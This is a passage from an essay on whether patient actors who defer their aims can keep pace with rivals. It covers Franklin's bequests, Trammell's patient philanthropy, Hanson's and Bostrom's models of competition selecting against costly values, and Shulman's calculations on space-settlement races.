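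Franklin expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years, which is what £1,000 becomes at 5% a year. According to *The Last Page*, a short history of the bequests, each city was then to spend £100,000 on public works and reinvest the rest, which would grow to £4,061,000 in another century. The city would then receive £1,061,000 and its state £3,000,000.

The funds grew more slowly than Franklin had hoped, partly because the apprenticeship system died out and fewer tradesmen wanted the loans. By 1907 Philadelphia's fund held $172,350, roughly a quarter of the projection for its first hundred years. The city gave $133,076 of this to the Franklin Institute, now a science museum. In 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million. Billy Penn gives about $2 million for Philadelphia's, whereas *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives about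 $520,000. The higher figure is more plausible, since the Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* records a second gift of $850,000 after the two hundred years were up.

If the higher figure is right, the roughly $39,000 that Philadelphia kept after 1907 grew about fiftyfold by 1990, or nearly 5% a year. That is close to the rate Franklin assumed, but American prices rose about fourteenfold over the same period, so the money's purchasing power grew less than fourfold. A saver who waits two centuries can earn the expected return and still be able to buy much less than expected.

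The greater danger came from people who wanted the money for something else. Grunge's *Here's Who Inherited Benjamin Franklin's Money After He Died*, a popular account, reports that in 1958 Massachusetts passed a law to end the Boston trust early and give all its money to a technical school. The matter went to court, and the trust lasted until 1990. From 1960, more than 7,000 medical students received loans from money Franklin had meant for tradesmen. When the trust ended, Massachusetts had a two-year budget deficit of nearly $1 billion, as the book chapter *Bicentennial* notes. In Philadelphia, the mayor proposed spending the money on a party with performers including Aretha Franklin. A court-appointed lawyer representing Benjamin Franklin's interests objected, and most of the money went to help recent graduates of the city's high schools.

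Both funds survived, and some of the money still reached young people starting out, which is a good result for instructions written in the eighteenth century. But Franklin had advantages that few patient actors can expect. He was famous, courts in both states enforced his will for two hundred years, and nobody was competing with him. The funds also served his aim throughout, because the loans were both the investment and the charity.

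### Patient philanthropy

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the Oxford economist Philip Trammell works out when a donor today should do something similar by comparing investment returns with changes in the cost of doing good. If investments return 5% a year, the cost of saving a life rises by 3%, and the fund loses 1% a year on average to theft, taxes or mismanagement, waiting increases the number of lives saved by only about 1% a year, so doubling it would take about seventy years. If the cost rises by 5% instead, waiting reduces the number of lives saved.

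*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) adds other donors who support the same cause but care more about the near future. Suppose two foundations pay for research into a disease, and the less patient one will spend most of its money over the next ten years anyway. Anything the patient foundation spends in those years partly replaces what the other would have given. The patient foundation's money does more good later, once the other has run out. In the simplest cases, the patient donor spends nothing early on and the impatient donor spends nothing later. The impatient donor gains because it can spend freely now and leave the later years to the patient one.

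Trammell's patient donor openly postpones its giving, and the other donors respond by free-riding on it. This reaction is much milder than the early attack a rising state might fear, because the donors all want the same thing. A rival with opposed aims would have no reason to welcome a fund being built up to defeat it.

Critics of patient philanthropy mostly doubt the inputs to the calculation. Poor people's needs are often cheapest to meet now, and helping a child today can yield compounding returns through better health and schooling. The present may also be an unusually important time, in which case money spent later would buy less influence. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that favours waiting, acknowledges that it has no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. American law also makes waiting harder by requiring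 most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. Trammell accepts that financial losses and changes in society's values are real dangers, but in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, he argued that the gains from growth and later knowledge outweigh them.

Becker's proof also suggests that waiting earns a high return only while most other people are impatient. If patient funds came to own much of the world's capital, they would drive its return down towards their own low discount rates, and each would gain less by waiting longer.

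### Hanson on the selection of long views

Most powerful organisations do not plan for the distant future, which is odd if patience wins so reliably. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks they eventually will. His *Long Views Are Coming* describes history as a contest to control the distant future in which nearly all contestants have acted on short-term cues. Foragers planned little beyond the current hunt, farmers had to learn to save grain for winter and seed for spring, and modern organisations manage modest plans a few years ahead. Hanson expects competition to keep favouring those that can plan further ahead, until actors with long views dominate. He welcomes this because he thinks neglect of the long run is the biggest thing going wrong in the world today. He also thinks the change needs little coordination, since each firm, religion or nation gains by learning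 to plan ahead.

His explanation for the delay is that long-term plans are usually bad. A manager may lose their career when a five-year plan fails, but can build a comfortable one on a fifty-year plan that fails after they retire. He suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to make forecasters more accountable. His explanation fits the survival formula well, since a patient investor who misjudges the distant future can lose to one who is less patient but better informed.

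The argument is weaker on timing. Selection can favour long-sighted organisations only if some exist, as Alchian's remark about the race implies, and human managers with short views control nearly all existing organisations. Selection is also slow. If its wealth grows one percentage point a year faster, a patient organisation that starts with a thousandth of its rival's wealth needs about 690 years to catch up, and wars, inflation and spendthrift heirs have ended most fortunes much sooner.

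Hanson proposes to remedy short-sighted management by freeing some organisations from tight human control and letting them reinvest all their assets, so that competition selects the ones that grow best. He admits that he hesitates at the prospect of powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people. That prospect should also worry anyone who hopes to use such an organisation to pursue their aims later. Competition would favour organisations that grow, whether or not they still intended to spend the money as their founders wished.

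## The case that competition eliminates costly values, 1998 to 2004

Patient investors do well where courts stop people from taking one another's savings. Two writers asked what competition would do without that protection. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how settlers would behave in a race across space, where nobody owns a star until they reach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked whether competition could eliminate happiness, and perhaps consciousness, from the future. He doubted that those who value these things could invest first and enjoy them later.

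### A race in which only speed counts

Hanson wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. Carl Sagan and William Newman had suggested that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson thought such claims relied too much on astronomers' intuitions about society. He asked which settlers would still be at the frontier after a very long competition to expand. Whatever settlers want, those who expand more slowly than others fall behind, so the frontier eventually contains only the fastest.

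Hanson models space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A "seed", a craft that can build a colony from local materials, lands at an oasis, and the colony grows until it launches more seeds. The first seed to land at an empty oasis keeps it, because Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce an earlier claim. These unclaimed resources are the cosmic commons of the paper's title. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone, but that settlers start out with varied values and each colony makes its own decisions.

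A colony chooses how long to grow before launching (s), how far its seeds fly (x), how fast they fly (v) and how well they withstand collisions, which Hanson calls hardness (h). Growing for longer gives it more resources, R(s), after it has paid for a launching facility. Each seed costs C to launch, and C depends on the seed's speed and hardness. Many seeds break down or hit dust on the way, so a colony has to launch A of them for one to survive on average. The expected number of surviving seeds per colony is therefore:

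G = R(s) / (C × A)

The time from one landing to the next is T = s + x/v, where s includes braking time. A line of colonies that covers a distance x in each generation advances at speed x/T. The settlers at the frontier are those who maximize x/T while keeping G at one or more, since a line with fewer than one survivor per colony dies out.

An example helps explain why colonists would sacrifice so much for a small gain in speed. Suppose a colony grows for 100 years and then sends its seeds ten light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, so its line advances ten light-years every 200 years. On average, 100 of its seeds survive. A rival can launch after 99 years, but only by cutting its survivors from 100 to one. The rival is only half a percent faster, but after a million years it is about 250 light-years ahead and surrounded by empty oases. Descendants that drop back a little can multiply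 there before the slower line arrives.

Settlers can trade any surplus of survivors for speed in this way, so in equilibrium only one seed per colony survives on average, however many the colony launches. Settlers will also put a great deal of resources into making seeds harder. If the risk per light-year is constant and one ordinary seed in a million survives, one in a thousand will survive if the seeds are twice as hard, so a colony should be willing to use up to a thousand times as many resources on each. Either way, nearly everything the colony produces goes into seeds that never arrive.

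This leaves nothing for other aims. A line that devoted 1% of its resources to happy lives, and otherwise copied the winners, would have 0.99 surviving seeds per colony instead of one. Its numbers would halve about every 69 generations, much as the investor who spent 1% a year fell behind. It could restore its numbers by growing for longer before each launch, but it would then fall behind the frontier.

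According to *Space races*, a later study of settlement over long distances, the short hops in Hanson's model give selection many generations to act. If seeds flew much further in a single journey, there would be fewer generations, and the line that spends 1% on happy lives would lose much less.

Hanson's paper circulated as a manuscript. Hanson (1999) reported in a mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, but Bostrom's essay still lists it as unpublished.

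### Colonies behind the frontier

Nearly all of the settled universe eventually lies behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more than what happens at the edge. Colonies fall back through bad luck, such as a late launch or a slow flight. Hanson gives the value of a colony, U, as the best result its settlers can get from:

U = G × Q × U′

Here Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds its target empty, and U′ is the value of a colony at the place and time where it lands. The equation has no term for anything that settlers enjoy on the spot, so they value only descendants, especially those close to the frontier. As settlers fall behind the frontier, they grow for longer before launching, accept poorer oases and put more resources into finding out which oases are still empty. They also have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep up with the advancing wave. Unlike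 the patient household in Becker's model, they never stop saving to enjoy their income.

If launching seeds uses up the resources that allow fast growth, any colonists left at the oasis want to leave as soon as they can. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks almost untouched. Settlers ignore resources that yield too slowly, perhaps including most of a star's light. His answer to the astronomers' puzzle was therefore that a wave of settlers could have passed through our region long ago and left it looking empty. A slower wave of settlers with other preferences might live on what remained. Hanson called this perhaps the most serious possibility that his paper had hardly considered.

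Hanson's bleak picture of these regions assumes that colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that won the race. He reconsidered this assumption in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a book chapter about life in a million years' time. In a section on "staying behind", he argues that a line of settlers can remain competitive for a long time even if its far-behind colonies occasionally give up the chase and settle down, because those colonies had almost no chance of catching up anyway. He also assumes that conquering an oasis takes far more resources than it is worth, so the colonies are safe once they have developed their oases a little.

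The eventual population of a region then depends on each type's share of the frontier when it passed and on how often that type left settlers behind. Suppose 99% of the frontier colonies leave settlers at one oasis in 10,000, and the other 1% leave them at one in ten. The rarer type will start with about 91% of the permanently settled oases, and its descendants can spread to the empty ones nearby.

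Hanson concludes that competition selects "only weakly" against staying behind, so these regions could reflect whatever settling habits the frontier colonists happened to have. This is close to deferral, because the settlers compete at full strength until they are out of the race and then live as they like. But colonists who give up too easily lose out, since some of those who persist get lucky and return to the frontier. Selection also allows settlers to be happy but does not make them so. Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants.

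### Bostrom's two bleak futures

In an essay he circulated in draft in 2001 and finished in 2004, Bostrom asked how a population that enjoys life today might become as single-minded as Hanson's settlers. He wanted to challenge the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced minds and culture, will go on improving things. He did not predict that the population would change in this way.

In one scenario, people learn to upload their minds by running detailed copies of their brains on computers. The uploads make many copies of themselves and compete for work. To become more efficient, they start to outsource mental tasks they used to do themselves. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to manage its affairs according to its goals. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are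 less efficient and gradually lose ground. The result could be a society with enormous wealth and technical ability but nobody conscious to benefit from it. Bostrom accepts that modules might work best in groups resembling human minds, but he sees no strong reason to expect this.

In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help anyone compete in the future. The most successful worker might spend all day on dull, repetitive tasks that raise some measure of economic output slightly.

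Bostrom, like Assadi, thinks that population growth could end the present prosperity, which seems to count against both scenarios. People now have far fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads might double in days. Unless something limited copying, even settlers expanding at the speed of light could not find new resources fast enough to keep up with the population.

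Bostrom also considers whether play might survive because it advertises the player's qualities, as a peacock's tail does. He is sceptical, because many displays in nature serve to attract mates and uploads may not reproduce sexually. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly may also provide better evidence of its abilities, using fewer resources, than the mind could by writing poetry. Even if such displays survived, they might not be worth having. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

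Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness maximisers, which do whatever most increases their own numbers or resources. Eudaemonic agents could lose by running out of resources and dying out. They could also lose while surviving indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, if their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

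He doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever. Even if they survived securely, he would regard their shrinking share as a disaster, because fitness maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. As with the two investors, though, a shrinking share does little harm to someone who wants only a fixed amount, such as a pleasant home for their descendants.

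### Investing now and enjoying later

Bostrom discusses several remedies, one of which is to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He then considers an objection that amounts to a case for deferral. Governments do not normally tax investment to make people enjoy themselves sooner, because people can decide when to spend their own money. Eudaemonic agents could therefore put their resources into efficient, joyless enterprises today and use the proceeds to live well later. If they value a good life enough, they will pay for it without a subsidy. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would produce this result.

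One doubt is that property may not be secure. Very powerful fitness maximisers could rob eudaemonic agents through a coup, a series of small attacks, or unfair laws that they persuade governments to pass. Eudaemonic agents could also rob fitness maximisers, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they "would be less productive". However, agents that defer their aims and invest everything can be as productive as their rivals and defend themselves just as well. They become less productive when they start to spend, and if property is still insecure then, they have only postponed the robbery. The doubt is therefore strong for agents that stop competing before their position is secure, but it doesn't show that agents will fall behind while they wait.

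Bostrom adds that enforcing existing property rights would not protect the cosmic commons, which nobody owns yet. In a footnote he suggests that eudaemonic agents might claim some new territory, but that these opportunities would run out because fitness maximisers, being "ex hypothesi more efficient", would get there first. He explicitly assumes this greater efficiency. Agents that postponed their aims would arrive later only if something other than current spending on those aims slowed them down, such as a refusal to use certain means.

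His doubt about unstable values is harder for a deferring agent to answer. The original eudaemonic agents might die, change their minds or have offspring with different aims. If some of them become fitness maximisers, at least as many fitness maximisers must become eudaemonic for the numbers to hold steady. Suppose that 1% of eudaemonic agents switch in each generation, but only 0.1% of fitness maximisers switch the other way. Even if deferral removed every difference in efficiency, so that both types grew equally fast, the eudaemonic share of the population would eventually fall to about 9% (0.1 divided by 1.1).

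As partial remedies, Bostrom suggests that digital minds could check every copy for errors and keep backups in several places, so that accidents rarely killed them. They could also make "safety pacts". Before modifying its own mind, an agent would give others it trusts, perhaps including a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the agent would not have approved of it beforehand.

These measures work less well against the effects of growth, learning and new combinations of abilities, which are hard to predict. Bostrom thinks that preventing every unwanted change might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. An agent that refuses to learn or reorganise will also probably fall behind rivals that do both.

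The remaining doubt is that the continued existence of happy beings may be a public good, which people can benefit from without paying. Suppose a million people each value a flourishing distant future at £1,000, and each contribution of £100 raises its probability by one in a million. A contributor pays £100 for an expected personal benefit of a tenth of a penny, so nobody has a selfish reason to contribute, although if everyone did, each would get something they value at £1,000 for £100. Bostrom fears that everyone will spend their money on other goals and that the eudaemonic type will disappear, even though almost everyone wanted it to survive.

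This doubt applies to large groups of people who each care a little about the outcome and are happy for someone else to pay. It does not apply to an agent saving for its own later enjoyment, or to a government that can tax its citizens. Someone who valued the distant future at more than £100 million would also contribute without any help. The doubt is therefore a good reason not to expect the market to save enough for a flourishing future, but a weak objection to deferral by a single determined actor.

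### Suppressed inclinations and permanent alliances

Bostrom then considers what would happen if disputes over property turned into a general war for resources. An ecologist might expect the less efficient of two species in the same niche to die out. Bostrom adds in brackets that some eudaemonic agents may survive, but only by losing their eudaemonic inclinations or keeping them "perpetually suppressed" to stay competitive.

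Here he allows that an agent with costly values might keep up with its rivals by not acting on those values. But the agent can never start acting on them, so the world contains no more happiness than if the agent had never wanted any. An agent that postponed its aims but never reached a secure position would produce the same result.

Bostrom is not convinced that the war would end this way, because intelligent agents can form alliances that plants and animals cannot. Eudaemonic agents and fitness maximisers would probably fight on both sides. Advanced minds might also be able to make their alliances permanent, using mind scanning to prove their intentions and motivation-control technology to keep those intentions from changing. When war broke out, the rival coalitions would bid for the support of unaffiliated agents, and some eudaemonic agents could obtain a promise of protection in return.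 If their coalition won, its other members could not break the promise, so these agents would be safe forever.

Such a technology would solve the commitment problem that can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. It would also give deferring agents a clear point at which to stop waiting. They might get better terms than other eudaemonic agents, since having invested everything instead of spending on their aims, they would have more to offer a coalition.

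But this route is dangerous, because agents that join the losing side may get nothing and the war would destroy many of the resources at stake. Bostrom also has to assume that nobody uses a weapon capable of killing everyone, which he admits is a significant assumption. If the technology for permanent commitments arrived too late, eudaemonic agents might have little left to bargain with.

### Why Bostrom concluded that only a singleton would do

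A victorious alliance of this kind would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom thinks it would be better to create a singleton directly than to reach one through war. His definition covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code, if the code provided for its own enforcement.

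He reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Trying to prevent fitness maximisers from arising would fail because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Society therefore has to change what competition rewards, for example through taxes and subsidies. A single country could do this within its borders, but it would then produce less than it could, and countries that cared only about production would outgrow it. A singleton avoids this because it has no external rivals, although it must still stop internal ones from overthrowing its constitution.

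A country that foresaw its rivals outcompeting it might also cut back on eudaemonic activities in advance, so the damage could appear almost immediately. Bostrom treats this as a further loss, and it would be one if the country never returned to those activities. But a country that was only postponing them would make the same cuts, and would lose little if a long secure period followed.

Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests that a singleton would also have limited time to act. While the economy around Earth is growing quickly, a central power can send richer and more advanced forces after any settlers who break away. It can no longer control the frontier once that growth slows and enough settlers with different aims are far enough away. Bostrom proposes that a singleton could put off settling space until it knew how to give all its colonisers a lasting desire to obey its basic laws. It could wait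 without falling behind because it would have no rivals.

When Bostrom shared his finished essay on an internet mailing list, one reader objected that two alien civilisations would almost never reach superintelligence at the same time. The older civilisation would have such a large lead that it could be less efficient and still stay ahead. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that the real problem is competition between agents within one civilisation. A lead that large is much less likely there.

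The claim that only a singleton could help is still too strong. Bostrom defines a singleton broadly enough to include many forms of voluntary cooperation. Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved along one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. A stable global version of this could count as a singleton.

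However, a world in which many independent powers can each defend what they hold would not count. A eudaemonic country could survive there, though its share of total wealth might shrink as others kept expanding. Its share of territory need not shrink if it had claimed territory as fast as its rivals and began to subsidise good lives only when there was nothing left to claim, as the happy civilisation does in the 2012 thought experiment.

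### Premises that rule out matching

Bostrom's central premise is that if some people choose a eudaemonic life while others maximise their fitness, the fitness maximisers will prevail "by assumption". Assuming this is reasonable, because he is asking what people could do if evolution were heading towards one of his bleak futures. But it means the essay cannot show that agents with costly values would lose if they imitated their rivals. The ecological argument also starts by assuming that one kind of agent is more efficient than the other, and the argument about countries concerns a country that is already sacrificing production to subsidise good lives.

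Bostrom's definition of a eudaemonic agent makes this easy to miss, because it combines what an agent values with how it currently lives. Someone who worked without rest for a thousand years in order to live well afterwards would behave like a fitness maximiser during that time without adopting its aims. Bostrom has no category for such a person, apart from his brief remark about suppressed inclinations.

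Deferral would also be easier in his world of all work and no fun than in his scenario where uploads outsource their functions to modules. An agent that gave up leisure could return to it later, provided that it still wanted to. An upload that outsources its functions may have to give up consciousness itself, leaving no conscious mind to decide when to return. It could store a copy of its original mind and instruct the modules to restart it once the competition was over, but it would have to trust them to obey after they had gained control of everything it owned.

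Hanson's model assumes less about what agents with other values can do. Selection at the frontier depends on how colonies behave there, and he allows their behavior to vary by place and time. Settlers who intended to create happy lives eventually, but used the fastest strategy until then, would lose nothing to their rivals during the race. Hanson's 1998 paper leaves out such settlers because he assumes that all colonists have the same preferences when he predicts what those behind the frontier will do. The 2008 chapter allows for them, since colonies that have fallen too far behind can stop racing and use their oases for something else.

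## The reply that waiting costs almost nothing, 2012 to 2013

In his blog post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman (2012) built his argument around the settlers whom Hanson's 1998 paper left out. The thought experiment about two civilisations in an empty universe comes from this post. The Eudaimonians want happy lives, while their rivals, the Locusts, want only to spread. Locust-like values treat growth and the consumption of resources as the goal itself.

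If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, nobody could do much to make the distant future good. But an even split without waste would be half as good as a universe belonging only to the Eudaimonians. Shulman expects something close to an even split if the Eudaimonians defer their happy lives until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies. Their only handicap during the race would then be having to carry their aims with them.

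### What a probe would have to carry

The fastest settlers would probably be von Neumann probes, self-copying machines much like Hanson's seeds. Each would need control software, maps of the sky and a huge technical library anyway, perhaps many exabytes of data. Shulman guesses that instructions to create good lives later would add about one part in a billion, or one gigabyte per exabyte.

Data also makes up little of a probe's mass, since engines, shielding and construction equipment weigh far more. He therefore guesses that the directions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts over a journey of 10 billion light-years. At close to the speed of light, they would arrive less than four days late.

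The directions could be even shorter if, instead of describing a good life, they required the probe to obey later orders that travel behind the frontier. Nobody would then have to define a good life before launch, but the probes would have to distinguish genuine orders from forged ones for billions of years. Either way, every copy has to keep the directions intact. Shulman, like Bostrom, relies on error checking for this, and he thinks mutation is a much smaller problem for computers than for animals.

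### How large a speed penalty would matter

Shulman does not calculate how much territory a slightly slower civilisation would win, but the geometry is simple if space is static and both sides start together. Let their homes be *d* light-years apart, and let one side be slower by a fraction *e*. Directly behind the slower side's home, the faster side has *d* extra light-years to cover, so it catches up only after about *d*/*e* light-years. Between the two homes, they meet about halfway. The slower side therefore gets to everything inside a sphere about *d*/*e* across before its rival does, and the faster side takes everything outside. The sphere's radius is:

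r = (1 − e)d / (1 − (1 − e)²) ≈ d / (2e)

If the two sides' homes are ten light-years apart, a 1% speed penalty leaves the slower side with a region about 500 light-years in radius, a small part of one galaxy. A penalty of one in a trillion leaves it with a radius of 5 trillion light-years. Even that would be a vanishing share of infinite space, and Shulman accepts that any speed penalty would be too much in that case.

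But the reachable region of space is limited, because space is expanding at an accelerating rate and light that leaves Earth today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region this light can reach the "affectable universe". It has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. The slower side's sphere is equally large when *e* is 10 / (2 × 16.5 billion), or about three parts in 10 billion. Shulman's guess is about 300 times smaller.

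The slower side's home lies close to the edge of its sphere, so even a sphere as large as the affectable universe would cover only part of that universe. If the sphere has radius *r* and the affectable universe has radius *R*, the slower side's share of the affectable universe is 1/2 − 3R/(16r) when *r* is at least half of *R*, and (r/R)³ when *r* is smaller.

| Speed penalty | Radius of the slower side's sphere (light-years) | Its share of the affectable universe |
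|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | Almost nothing |
| 1 in a million | 5 million | Almost nothing |
| 1 in a billion | 5 billion | 3% |
| 3 in 10 billion | 16.5 billion | 31% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 50 billion | 44% |
| 1 in a trillion | 5 trillion | 49.9% |

These figures also hold in expanding space if one uses today's distances between galaxies and the probes maintain a constant fraction of the speed of light. Ord explains that a craft at half the speed of light can reach half as far as light can. At that speed, the race would be shorter, and the slower side could tolerate twice the penalty.

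This all assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord says that the evidence for the model is substantial but that some observations cast doubt on it, and that a universe without accelerating expansion might not have these limits. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), an essay on how a civilisation might use distant galaxies, gives the same warning. Without a limit, the race could last long enough for a trillionth to matter.

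The result also depends on the starting distance of ten light-years. Rivals from the same planetary system would start much closer together. If their launch sites were as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, a penalty of one in a trillion would leave the slower side with a sphere about 8 million light-years in radius. The Locusts would then get nearly the whole universe through geometry alone.

The Eudaimonians can still compete in this case because of luck. Shulman points out that meteorite impacts, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would affect arrival times far more than a slowdown of one part in a trillion. Suppose that each side's arrival time at a galaxy 10 billion light-years away varies independently, with a standard deviation of one year. A side with the one-in-a-trillion penalty would arrive four days later on average, but would still have a 49.7% chance of arriving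 first. With a penalty of one in 10 billion, it would arrive a year later on average, and its chance would fall to about 24%.

A late start does much more damage than a slightly heavier probe. Suppose both sides travel at nearly the speed of light from homes ten light-years apart. If the Eudaimonians leave one year after the Locusts, their share of the distant galaxies falls from 50% to 45%. A five-year delay reduces it to 25%, and after ten years the Locusts have already reached their home. A civilisation with no rivals loses far less by waiting. Ord calculates that the affectable universe shrinks by only about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of it and a delay of a billion years about 20%. He concludes that waiting millions of years would be worthwhile if it made success noticeably more likely. The Eudaimonians can therefore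 put off creating happy lives with little loss, as long as they don't delay their launch while the Locusts are getting ready.

### Checking the guesses against a probe design

Shulman's figures of a billionth and a trillionth are guesses, and he offers no design to support them. Six months later, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a design in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars can also travel between galaxies, which makes the apparent absence of aliens even more puzzling. In their plan, automated machines take Mercury apart over 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors, which power launchers that send probes straight to every reachable galaxy.

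The part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. This figure is based partly on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Most of the rest of the probe's mass is braking fuel, because the launchers stay at home and the probe has to stop itself on arrival.

| Braking method | Mass at launch | Speed (fraction of light's) | Galaxies within reach | Collecting time needed to launch all probes |
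|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that their probe's data would weigh no more than a few grams, but that could be a tenth of a 30-gram machine, whereas Shulman assumed that the other parts would outweigh the data by orders of magnitude. If directions for good lives increase three grams of data by a billionth, they increase the machine's mass by one part in 10 billion. The braking fuel grows in proportion, so the whole probe becomes heavier by the same fraction.

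The effect on speed depends on how fast the probe is going. Its kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If the launch energy stays the same, a small increase in mass therefore reduces the speed as follows:

Δv/v ≈ −(γ − 1) / (γ³v²/c²) × Δm/m

At 99% of the speed of light, the multiplier is about 0.017, because extra energy adds very little speed at that point. The penalty is then 1.7 parts in a trillion, close to Shulman's guess. At half the speed of light, the multiplier is 0.4 and the penalty is 40 parts in a trillion. Even then, the Eudaimonians would get about 49% of the territory if they started ten light-years from their rivals.

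These numbers also limit how long the directions can be. The fast probe reaches the threshold of three parts in 10 billion when its 30-gram machine carries about half a microgram of extra data. At the storage density of DNA, that is about 60 terabytes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that recording the connections in one human brain would take about 100 terabytes. The Eudaimonians could therefore send a very detailed description of a good life, but a fast, light probe could not carry the stored minds of a whole city without falling behind. But Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit for the self-copying part is 500 tonnes, and a machine that heavy could carry about 17 million times as much extra data for the same penalty.

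The design could be far too optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg think its weakest points are their estimates of intergalactic dust and of how efficiently rockets turn fuel into thrust. If large dust particles were ten times denser than they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours. A later check, *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass*, finds that the thrust available from each kilogram of fuel may determine whether colonising space is feasible at all.

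Neither weakness much affects Shulman's comparison, because the Locusts would have to use the same rockets and cross the same dust. If nobody could leave the Milky Way, the race would cover about 100,000 light-years instead of billions, and the Eudaimonians could tolerate a penalty of around one in ten thousand. But probes would then hop from star to star, and selection would act over as many generations as in Hanson's model, whereas the plan for settling the whole universe needs only two or three generations of probes to reach nearly every star.

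Wealth at the time of launch could matter more than the weight of the directions. In *Space races*, Sandberg found that if two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources takes everything. It copies the other's launches and uses its surplus to make its own probes slightly faster. Suppose the Eudaimonians had spent 1% of their resources on happy lives before the race, leaving each probe with 1% less energy. At 99% of the speed of light, their probes would be about 0.017% slower, and their sphere would have a radius of 29,000 light-years, too small to contain the Milky Way. They could instead launch 1% fewer probes at full speed, but a richer rival that knew about this could do the same and still arrive first.

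This advantage disappears once both groups reach the maximum speed that dust or radiation allows. Extra wealth then buys only more probes, each of which is another chance to arrive first. Shulman's near-even split is therefore most plausible if such a speed limit exists and both sides can easily afford to reach it. Otherwise the Eudaimonians have to defer their aims as strictly before the launch as after it.

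### When burning resources stops paying

Hanson's settlers use up almost everything they find because there is always more frontier ahead. Shulman agrees that the Locusts would do this and that the Eudaimonians would have to do the same at first. A colony behind the frontier might turn a whole solar system into rockets for a one in 10 trillion chance of catching up. It might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send the leaders advice that made them a trillionth faster for a while. The Eudaimonians would accept these losses whenever they expected to end up with more resources for good lives.

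The expected gain from burning a solar system falls as the universe fills up. A one in 10 trillion chance of reaching the frontier is worth a solar system only if success would win more than 10 trillion systems that the Locusts would otherwise take. Ord estimates that the affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so such a gamble could make sense early on. It would no longer make sense once the unclaimed region held fewer than 10 trillion stars, about as many as in 40 Milky Ways. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last places they reached, and could cut back on burning well before then.

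Most of the territory is far away and the settlers reach it late, because seven-eighths of a sphere's volume lies in the outer half of its radius. Even if both sides burned everything in the inner half, they would destroy only an eighth of the total.

Ord calculates that settlers travelling at close to the speed of light would reach half of the accessible galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, so actors who waited until the race was over would still have starlight in most of this territory. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried the separate groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can cross between them. The owners of each group would then be secure against everyone outside it, though not against rivals within it.

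### Hanson's agreement and the objections

Hanson largely agreed in a comment under Shulman's post. He wrote that actors that control a large share of the initial frontier can control a large share of whatever remains unburned at the end. To do so, they must be patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else and settle down only where they have fallen too far behind, as in his 2008 chapter. He warned that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". According to another comment, programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

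His condition about the initial frontier matters because deferral cannot enlarge the Eudaimonians' share. If they launched 1% of the first probes, they could expect to end up with roughly 1% of the universe.

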